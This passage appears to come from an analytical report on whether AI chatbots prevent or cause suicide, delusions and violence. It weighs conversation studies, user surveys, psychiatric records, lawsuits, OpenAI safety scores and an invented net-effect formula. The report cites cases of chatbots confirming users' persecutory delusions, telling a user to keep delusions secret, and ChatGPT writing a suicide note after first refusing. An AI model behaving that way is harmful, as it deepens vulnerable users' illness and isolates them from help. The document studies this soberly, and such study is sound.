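It is just as hard to tell what caused the harm. Someone who is becoming psychotic may bring a delusion to a chatbot, and might have become equally ill reading internet forums or talking to nobody. The user and the chatbot can also influence each other, as when a strange message prompts a strange reply, which prompts a stranger message. The researchers knew the order of the messages but had no official diagnoses and no record of how most users' health had changed. They also couldn't observe how a user would have responded to a different reply. *DelusionEval* supplies one, but the user never reads it, and the next message in the log still answers the original chatbot.

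One clear failure in the logs is enough to disprove a claim that safeguards always work. To estimate how common such failures are, researchers need to choose conversations without knowing how they ended.

### What happens in ordinary traffic

AI companies have records of such conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this research while at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

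They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They called the first risk "reality distortion potential" and rated it severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or invented information.

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
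| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% |

These shares are much smaller than those in the harmed users' logs, but the conversations could be similar. In some, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that family members, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Some users then ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of those who acted on a false belief expressed no regret. People who act after a conversation often don't come back to tell the chatbot, so the true shares are probably higher than those in the table.

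A small share can also mean many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if the same rate applied. That is a big assumption because risk varied by topic. About 40% of Claude's conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had at least a moderate risk of any of the three kinds, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The overall rate could therefore be much higher on an app that people use mainly for companionship.

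The classification is also rough. Claude's ratings were usually within one level of a human's on a scale of only four levels, so a person might have rated a conversation moderate when Claude rated it severe. The study provides little evidence about violence, because its first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. If the man who planned to injure his brother had told Claude about his plan, that filter would probably have removed the conversation.

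The study also did not count the conversations in which Claude talked someone out of a delusion. It put both corrections and ordinary accurate answers in the "none" category. It therefore measures one kind of possible harm in ordinary use, but not any offsetting benefit.

Users also gave more approval to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. This fits the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them. It also means a company cannot rely on user ratings to find these conversations.

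*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did look for a protective response. It examined a random sample of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, to see whether users who mentioned suicide or self-harm received crisis resources such as the 988 number. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has a separate safety filter that looks for messages about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed conversations that an LLM judge had flagged but the filter had missed, and found 80 that did involve these topics. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered resources in all six.

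From the 600 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of conversations. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost all of the 600 had nothing to do with suicide and could not have gone wrong in this way. All six cases involving users at risk were successes, but that is statistically compatible with a failure rate above 40%, so the 77 out of 80 is better evidence.

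Some users also disclose their thoughts in ways that no scripted test would include. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and how close they were to acting. The safety filter did not trigger when the user later wrote only in the code.

In one of the three conversations where Ash didn't mention crisis resources such as a helpline, it tried to calm a user who wanted to self-harm. The user left feedback saying the urge had gone away after the conversation. The researchers counted the conversation as a failure because they were measuring referrals, even though the user described being dissuaded.

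## What users, clinicians and families report

Most chat logs end before anyone knows whether the user carried out a plan. The Ash user who wrote back to say that their urge to self-harm had gone away was unusual. Other users can tell researchers how a conversation affected them, and clinicians and families can describe what they saw, but they all have to guess what would have happened without the chatbot.

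### Students who said a chatbot saved their lives

In late 2021, Stanford researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, an AI companion app (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*). Thirty of them, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had almost certainly, at least once, been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

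These students knew things that no log contains, such as how close they felt to acting. They also raised the subject themselves, so they were not simply agreeing with a leading question. Their statements are good evidence that some people in a crisis turn to a chatbot and feel it helped.

The students' reports are much weaker evidence that 30 people would have attempted suicide without Replika. Most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, and the students may have overestimated how much Replika helped, as some crisis-line callers seem to have done with their calls.

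The 3% figure is often repeated in a slightly different form. The paper's summary says that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", and the review by Elbarbary and colleagues uses similar words. Ending suicidal thoughts is a different benefit from deciding against an attempt, since a person can decide against an attempt and still think about suicide every day.

The 3% is also not a success rate, because most of the 1,006 students may never have been suicidal. The share of at-risk students who credited Replika would be 30% if 100 students had been suicidal, and 7.5% if 400 had been.

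Maples and colleagues emailed people on Replika's user list and accepted only those who had used the app for over a month, so someone who felt worse after a week and deleted it could not take part. They warn that selection bias makes it too early to draw conclusions. Replika was also a different product in 2021, when it combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. The scripts or the crisis line may account for some of the reported benefit.

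People also post accounts like these online without being surveyed. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) analyses 230 Reddit posts about using AI in distress, and paraphrases those it describes to protect the writers. One person said that talking to AI every day was terrible but was keeping them alive. Another said that a chatbot had told them to keep their delusions secret because other people would think they were crazy. Such posts show that both kinds of experience occur, but people post what they find worth telling, so counting posts would not show which is more common.

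### A survey of people with recent mental health problems

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 US adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. All had recent mental health problems, and about half had had suicidal thoughts that year. This makes the survey more relevant to harmful plans than most clinical trials, which excluded many such people.

Most participants (74.8%) said their conversations with the chatbots had "often" or "very often" been helpful or relieving. Only 3.0%, about six people, said the conversations had been harmful or destabilising that often.

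People who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as people who did not, but they reported more harmful behaviour by the chatbot (d = 0.57), more reliance on it (d = 0.47) and more harmful experiences (d = 0.42). These small to medium differences do not show up in the overall average, and a company that looked only at satisfaction would not notice them.

More than half of all participants (54.0%) had met at least one behaviour that Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating. The definition is broad. It covers a chatbot that

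- encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour,
- discouraged the person from talking to other people or professionals, or suggested keeping something secret from them, or
- reinforced a belief that was ungrounded, paranoid or unrealistic.

Any one of these was enough, and participants decided for themselves what counted. The harmful behaviour could have been skipping meals or drinking, and reinforcing a belief is validation rather than facilitation, as scripted tests use those terms. The 54.0% therefore does not mean that chatbots helped half of these people with a plan to hurt themselves. The broad definition also helps explain how 54.0% could report such behaviour when only 3.0% often had harmful conversations.

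| Participants | Reported at least one of the three behaviours |
|---|---|
| No active suicidal thoughts | 44.1% |
| Active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 66.7% |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year (21 people) | 90.5% |

People who used chatbots more often were not noticeably more likely to report these behaviours, so time spent with chatbots does not fully explain the pattern in the table. People who are more unwell may bring up subjects on which chatbots respond badly, or they may remember conversations more negatively. The chatbots may also have made some of them worse, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations.

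The survey's closest measure of dissuasion is a question about staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Of the 107 people who considered this goal very or extremely important, 65 (61%) said AI helped them achieve it often or almost every time. But of the survey's eight goals, this one had the largest gap between how much people cared about it and how often AI helped.

### Which suggestions people followed

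Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of the participants, and nearly all of those participants approved of the suggestion. But they were not detectably more likely than others to contact a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Participants who received a suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49).

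These results don't show that chatbots should stop recommending professionals. The interval for the first result is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. Almost all participants had received the suggestion, so there were few others to compare them with, and 71.3% of participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional. Similarly, most of the crisis-line callers who followed referrals were already in treatment.

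The result for friends and family could also reflect support that people already had. Someone who tells a chatbot about a supportive sister is more likely both to hear "call your sister" and to call her. Still, the suggestion would be easy to test in an experiment, and the participants' reasons for using AI make it plausible that it helps. The most common reason, which 62.4% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 30.7% said that professional help was unaffordable. A crisis number does little for someone who feels they would be a burden, whereas a chatbot could help them word a short message to a friend.

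About a fifth of participants (21.3%) were also afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One person worried that nobody would be available to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they were admitted to hospital.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that the people at highest risk were the least keen on being referred to someone else. They asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about suicide. People without suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a human to replies that continued the conversation. People with two or more signs of high risk had little preference between the two. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. The replies people prefer in a survey may not be the ones that keep them safe, but people may stop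 using a chatbot that ignores their preferences.

### 185 accounts of harm

Many of the harmed users' chat logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group that also collects reports through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report.

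| Feature of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 102 |
| Delusional beliefs that the chatbot validated | 50 |
| Social isolation | 105 |
| Admission of suicidal thoughts | 11 |
| Harm to others | 5 |
| Death by suicide | 4 |

The figure for harm to others is not very reliable because the raters agreed poorly on it (a kappa of 0.27), although they agreed perfectly about the deaths.

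Like the chat logs, these reports cannot show how common such harm is. The form for relatives listed harms to choose from, including arrest, divorce and job loss, but had no question about benefits. Morrin and colleagues had no medical records to check the accounts against, and they describe their findings as an early signal rather than evidence of cause. Two of them have received OpenAI funding for other research, and another runs the Human Line Project.

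These reports can still provide useful signals. Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained a memory of earlier conversations. The timing is consistent with these changes causing harm, but more people were also using chatbots, and the form opened in August 2025, when the previous few months were fresh in people's minds.

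Relatives' reports also describe people whom a survey of users would probably miss. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise that one is ill, was 38 percentage points more common in these reports than in users' own. A person who still believes that a chatbot has revealed their cosmic mission is unlikely to report it as a harm. All four deaths were also reported by someone other than the user.

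### What clinicians wrote in patients' records

Psychiatric records avoid part of this problem, because the patients did not come forward to complain about chatbots. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 about nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found these terms in 181 notes about 126 patients.

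| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Use that may have harmed the patient's mental health | 38 |
| Of these, mainly delusions | 11 |
| Of these, mainly suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| Apparently constructive use for mental health | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

The constructive uses included learning about an illness, talking through problems and easing loneliness. Possible harm and constructive use were almost equally common in the notes, although headlines about the study mentioned mainly the harm. Neither number measures whether chatbots made patients better or worse. The researchers counted a patient who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, for example, as possibly harmed even if their condition had not worsened, and they counted uses as constructive even if the patient had not improved.

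In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. He must be right that many harmful cases went unrecorded, but the same applies to helpful ones. Helpful uses may be even more under-recorded, because a psychiatrist has more reason to note that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's paranoia than that it helped the patient through a bad evening.

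Individual case reports contain more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, not as the main cause of the illness. A clinician who knows the patient can make this judgement better than someone reading a chat log, although *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that patients sometimes admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it.

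### A death after advice to seek help

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had told to act as a therapist called Harry. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR, which describes it in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

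In her New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley writes that when Rottenberg told ChatGPT she was having suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and suggested a therapist, possibly medication, a safety plan and the 988 line. It also advised her to limit her access to things she might use to harm herself. These replies would have scored well in most scripted tests. It is not known whether she contacted 988. She was already seeing a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal.

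ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg but later wrote one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Chatbots also rarely asked this kind of question in scripted tests.

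But Whiteside knew how the log ended when she read it, which can make a missed opportunity look more obvious than it was. Nobody has given her this log mixed in with those of similar users who survived, to see whether the replies differ.

Reiley believes that without a chatbot to confide in, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to her friend, her therapist or her parents, and might be alive. She does not claim that the chatbot talked her daughter into suicide. "Harry didn't kill Sophie," she wrote in the essay. It is plausible that Sophie would have shown more distress, given how many people in the survey used AI to avoid burdening others. But someone so determined to hide her thoughts might have told nobody, and we cannot tell from the log which would have happened.

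OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. In May 2026 it added an optional feature called Trusted Contact. If a user who has named a contact talks about self-harm, trained staff review the situation and may send the contact a short message that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI did not tell NPR how many people use the feature. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, called it a small step in the right direction but noted that a user could avoid it by using a second account. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, so no court is examining what happened.

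### A school shooting and the claims against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five students and an educational assistant at a school, before dying by suicide. By September, survivors and victims' families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI in California, made up of seven earlier suits and 30 new ones described in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September.

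The accounts of the case mix established facts with allegations. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that summarises the Guardian's reporting, covers the province's claims. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) and *OpenAI Sued by Tumbler Ridge Shooting Victims* (2026), from the news aggregator One News Page, cover the survivors' claims.

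| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and did not alert police | Reported by the Guardian |
| Safety staff recommended telling police, and senior people overruled them | Alleged in the lawsuits; OpenAI denies the claims |
| ChatGPT induced the shooter to carry out the attack | Alleged in the survivors' lawsuits; OpenAI denies the claims |

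The suits differ over who overruled the staff. The province blames OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders, while the survivors blame the global affairs team. The province's allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the newspaper's report and the lawsuit are not independent sources.

The second statement in the table concerns what people at OpenAI did, and only the third concerns what the chatbot wrote. Even if the second is true, ChatGPT may have encouraged the shooter, argued against violence or done neither. It is also unclear what a warning to police would have achieved. They would have had about eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds to intervene. The number of other users whom OpenAI flagged for similar conversations, but who never hurt anyone, would help show how clear a warning sign the shooter's conversations were.

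These suits were at an early stage in autumn 2026, and many others are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October and that private plaintiffs brought five more cases at about the same time. The states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so the eight complaints are closer to one account of the evidence than to eight separate ones. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced a case over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged the attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

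A complaint gives the plaintiff's version of events, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. But a lawsuit, unlike a survey, can force a company to hand over full logs and internal emails. If these cases reach that stage, the records may show what staff knew about failures that outsiders can see only in part.

### Deaths are easier to see than changed minds

A death can lead to an inquest, a search of the person's phone, a newspaper article and a lawsuit, but nobody investigates when someone drops a plan. That person may not tell anyone, and may not even know that talking to the chatbot changed their mind.

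Suppose that in one year chatbots contribute to 20 suicides and prevent 200. If families discover the chatbot's role in half of the deaths, and one in 100 of the people who were dissuaded talks about it publicly, the public will hear of ten deaths and two rescues. Chatbots would seem to do five times as much harm as good, even though they prevented ten times as many suicides as they contributed to. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows only that we can't tell from a list of reported cases which effect is larger.

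Harm can also stay hidden. Rottenberg's family learned about Harry only because a friend thought to check her laptop. Other families may never look, or may be unable to unlock the device.

Surveys have the opposite bias, because people who have died cannot answer them. In the invented example, a survey could reach the 200 people who were saved but none of the 20 who died. Likewise, the survey in which 30 students credited Replika with their survival could not count any student who had died after talking to it, so the absence of deaths in its data does not show that there were none.

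Surveys miss other people besides those who have died. People who are in hospital, in prison or severely psychotic seldom answer online questionnaires, and people who have stopped using a chatbot are not on its mailing list. The surveys by Maples and colleagues and by Varadarajan and colleagues accepted only adults, while 13 of the 185 accounts of harm concerned people under 18.

The largest gap in these reports concerns violence. Neither survey asked about plans to attack someone, and people who have dropped such a plan after talking to a chatbot have good reason not to mention it. A student who writes that a chatbot stopped a suicide attempt can expect sympathy, but someone who writes that it stopped them from attacking their brother is admitting to a plan the police might investigate. The intended victim may never learn of the plan, and so may not be able to report it either.

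## Adding up harm prevented and harm caused

Researchers can't count the people who dropped a plan without telling anyone, so they would have to estimate the net effect from its parts. They would need to know how many people with a harmful plan talk to a chatbot, how likely those people were to act anyway, which replies they get, how much each kind of reply changes their risk, and how bad the outcome is. For one kind of harm, the parts fit together like this:

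**Net effect = N × r × [(1 − q) × b − q × h] × s**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| N | People with a harmful plan who talk to a chatbot in a given period | 1,000,000 |
| r | Their average chance of acting in that period without the chatbot | 0.5% |
| q | Share of them who get harmful replies | 10%, then 5% |
| b | Proportion by which helpful replies lower the risk | 5% |
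| h | Proportion by which harmful replies raise the risk | 50% |
| s | Severity of each outcome | 1 (every attempt counts the same) |

N × r is the number of people who would have acted anyway, and the part in square brackets is the average proportional change in their risk. A positive result means chatbots prevented more harm than they caused.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Out of a million at-risk users, 5,000 would attempt suicide without the chatbot.

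If 10% of users get harmful replies and 90% get helpful ones, the helpful replies prevent 5% of the 4,500 attempts that the second group would have made without the chatbot, or 225. The first group would have made 500 attempts, and the harmful replies increase that number by 50%, or 250. The chatbot therefore causes 25 more attempts than it prevents, even though most users get helpful replies.

If only 5% get harmful replies, the chatbot prevents about 237 attempts and causes 125, so there are about 112 fewer overall.

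Between these two cases is a break-even share, at which the chatbot prevents exactly as many attempts as it causes. There, (1 − q) × b equals q × h, which gives

**q = b / (b + h) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9.1%**

N and r cancel out, so the number of people who confide in chatbots affects the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad.

The example also assumes that every reply either helps or harms, but some do neither, such as a bare refusal that the user ignores. If 40% of users got replies with no effect, fewer people would benefit, and the break-even share would fall to about 5.5%.

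### How many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best figures for N. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may be in both groups. OpenAI gave no figure for people planning violence.

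The number of users has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion in September. If the 0.15% rate still held, about 1.5 million people a week would now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the February update gave no new percentage, and the users and models have changed.

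The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. Its system can't catch a useful share of them without some false alarms, which could make the estimate too high.

The figure could also be too low as a count of people at risk, because some people hide their plans and others have not formed one yet. The Techdirt opinion article *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* retells the story of a woman who went to the cinema with no thought of suicide and attempted it that night.

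Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would count returning users more than once. If the same 1.2 million people came back every week, N for the year would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. OpenAI has not said how many return.

For the same reason, the 0.15% is hard to compare with national surveys. According to Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and one age group, and it counts thoughts rather than signs of planning or intent. The much lower figure for ChatGPT therefore doesn't mean ChatGPT users are safer than other people.

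### What "91% compliant" measures

OpenAI's best-known safety figure measures how often its models comply with the company's desired behaviour. In a test on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 did so 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. This is not a direct measure of q, and it does not show that 9% of suicidal users got harmful replies. That reading would put ChatGPT almost exactly at the break-even point in the example.

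However, OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such tests typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already misbehaved. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore probably below 9%.

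A reply could also be "compliant" without helping the user. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade the replies in the company's standard safety tests, and the main measure is whether a reply contains anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. Under the broader standard behind the 91%, a reply could presumably fail for a fairly minor omission. Clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed only 71–77% of the time, so the 9% depends heavily on who sets the standard.

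Scores for the same model also change when OpenAI revises its tests. OpenAI reported that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 avoided forbidden content in 93.3% of hard conversations about suicidal intent. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a table in which the same version scored 89.3%. The failure rate was therefore either 6.7% or 10.7%, and the break-even share in the example lies between them.

OpenAI's one result from real traffic is an estimate that the update reduced the rate of non-compliant replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%. This is closer to the figure required for the formula, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, which would change the sign of the net effect in the example, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would not.

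### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports two kinds of self-harm test. One uses difficult prompts from real conversations. In the other, a simulated user reacts to the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones.

| Model | Passed on difficult prompts | Passed in simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
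| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced in the simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the new model on real users. The simulated users may behave too differently from real ones. Stamatis and colleagues similarly note that it is unknown how the language in simulated tests relates to that of real users. The trial on real users could also have missed a real decline in the quality of the model's replies. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 this way, it warned that the results had wide margins of error because bad replies were very rare and the trials were small.

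The simulated test's results are also per message, whereas q is per person. If each reply had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking the rules, about 65% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share lower. One bad reply among nine good ones may do less harm than ten bad ones, so researchers would need to judge whole conversations.

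OpenAI has released newer models since August, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes the same kinds of tests. Even good scores can't be used as q unless OpenAI also reports how often harmful conversations happen among real users at risk.

### The risk and the effects are mostly guesses

Researchers can estimate r using figures from other groups. In the US study of crisis-line callers from 2003 and 2004, 2.9% of the suicidal callers whom interviewers reached had attempted suicide within a few weeks. If ChatGPT users who disclose a plan faced the same risk, a million of them would make 29,000 attempts, not 5,000. But people who call a crisis line may be in more danger than people who mention suicide to a chatbot, and the callers had already talked to a counsellor, so their figure does not measure the risk without help.

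There is no direct evidence for b or h. The trial of counsellor training measured only how callers changed during the call. A trial could estimate b by randomly giving some users improved replies, but estimating h the same way would mean deliberately giving people harmful ones. Court cases and chat logs may show that a harmful reply contributed to a death, but not by what percentage such replies raise the risk on average.

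These guesses matter a great deal. The table shows the break-even share for different values of b and h.

| | Harmful replies raise risk by 10% | By 50% | By 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful replies cut risk by 1%** | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| **By 5%** | 33.3% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| **By 10%** | 50.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

A chatbot that gave harmful replies to 5% of at-risk users would do more good than harm in six of these nine cases and the reverse in the other three. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, so even if we measured q perfectly, we might not know whether the chatbot does more good than harm.

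### When harmful replies reach the people at highest risk

In the example so far, everyone has the same chance of a harmful reply. But in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with suicidal thoughts reported more harmful behaviour by chatbots than other users did. If people at higher risk within the at-risk group also get more harmful replies, an average can be misleading.

Suppose 100,000 of the million users are at especially high risk and would make half of the 5,000 attempts. The chatbot still gives harmful replies to 5% of all users, or 50,000 people, but 20,000 of those people are in the high-risk group.

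| Group | Attempts without the chatbot | Share who get harmful replies | Change in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at highest risk | 2,500 | 20% | 150 more |
| 900,000 others | 2,500 | 3.3% | 79 fewer |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 5% | 71 more |

When harmful replies were spread evenly, the same 5% led to about 112 fewer attempts. Now that high-risk users get a larger share of them, the net effect is 71 more attempts, but a company that tracked only the overall share would see no difference. The net effect changes from fewer attempts to more once about 14% of the high-risk group get harmful replies, compared with about 4% of everyone else.

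This happens because a harmful reply does more damage to someone who was already likely to act. The formula works for mixed groups if q weights people by their risk. Here, users who get harmful replies would have made 11.7% of the attempts, above the break-even share of 9.1%.

It is unclear how much chatbots' failure rates vary with the user's level of risk. People in a serious crisis may talk for longer, and long conversations weakened GPT-5.4's objections to self-harm, so failures may be more common among these users. But scores on *DistressBench* barely varied with how close the user was to acting. Companies could help answer the question by reporting failure rates separately for each level of risk.

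### Compared with what

In the example, 5,000 people would attempt suicide without the chatbot, but that number depends on what people would do instead of using it. If 5% of replies are harmful and they are spread evenly, about 4,888 attempts happen with the chatbot. In the table, the 4,888 stays the same and only what people would do instead changes. The figures and the ranking of the alternatives are again invented.

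| What users would do without the chatbot | Attempts in that case | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to nobody | 5,000 | 112 fewer |
| Use a search engine | 4,950 | 62 fewer |
| Talk to a friend | 4,750 | 138 more |
| Call a crisis line | 4,500 | 388 more |

The chatbot behaves identically in every row, yet it seems to save people in the first two and harm them in the last two. Without it, different users would do different things. If 70% would have talked to nobody, 15% would have searched online, 10% would have talked to a friend and 5% would have called a crisis line, and all four groups were at equal risk, the chatbot would prevent about 55 attempts.

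Comparing chatbots with a crisis line sets too high a standard for most people, since few people in crisis use 988. But some of the others do have someone to turn to, since most of the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues were already in clinical care. Even for one person, it can be unclear what would have happened without a chatbot. Without ChatGPT, Sophie Rottenberg might have confided in someone close to her or told nobody.

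Comparing chatbots with search engines matters most when someone wants dangerous information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that people can also find such information on Google (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). If so, a chatbot that supplies it adds less harm than it would if there were no other source. However, a search engine does not usually tell a man with a grievance that his brother deserves to suffer, so the comparison is a weaker defence of a chatbot that does.

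A company deciding whether to release a new model can avoid much of this problem by comparing it with the old one. Reducing harmful replies from 10% to 5% prevents about 138 attempts in the example, whatever people would do without a chatbot. This is an improvement even if nobody knows whether the chatbot does more good than harm overall. The benefit would be smaller if the company replaced the harmful replies with refusals that had no effect, or if the new model drove people away.

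The "with the chatbot" condition can also include other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets users choose a person whom ChatGPT may alert. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI aims to have trained staff review each case in under an hour. An estimate for users with a trusted contact would measure the combined effect of the model, the staff and the contact. It would also have to include anyone who stopped mentioning suicide because they did not want the contact to know.

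### Altman's 1,500 people a week

In the same interview, Altman made a rough estimate that people sometimes treat as a measure of ChatGPT's harm. He said that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. From these figures he estimated that, "assuming this is right", about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves.

The first number is slightly high. Fortune (2025) cites a World Health Organization figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, or about 13,800 a week, which would reduce the estimate to about 1,400. The calculation also assumes that people who die by suicide are as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT. They could be more likely, because they are lonely or in distress, or less likely, if many are old or have no internet access.

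Altman then went further and said, "They probably talked about it." Neither of his two numbers supports this, because someone can use ChatGPT without ever mentioning suicide.

Even if all 1,500 had told ChatGPT about their plans, the figure would not measure how many died because of it. The same calculation would give 1,500 suicides a week among users of any product that a tenth of the world uses, such as a brand of toothpaste. Techdirt similarly argues, in discussing lawsuits, that a person's use of an AI tool before their death does not mean the tool caused it.

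The figure doesn't measure lives saved either, because it counts only people who died. If 1,600 of these users would have died each week without ChatGPT, the 1,500 deaths Altman counted mean that it saves 100 people a week on balance. If only 1,400 would have died, the same count means that it causes 100 additional deaths a week.

Altman acknowledged that ChatGPT probably had not saved these people and perhaps could have said something better. In the same interview, he said he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT has saved, but he gave no number.

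### Adding different kinds of harm

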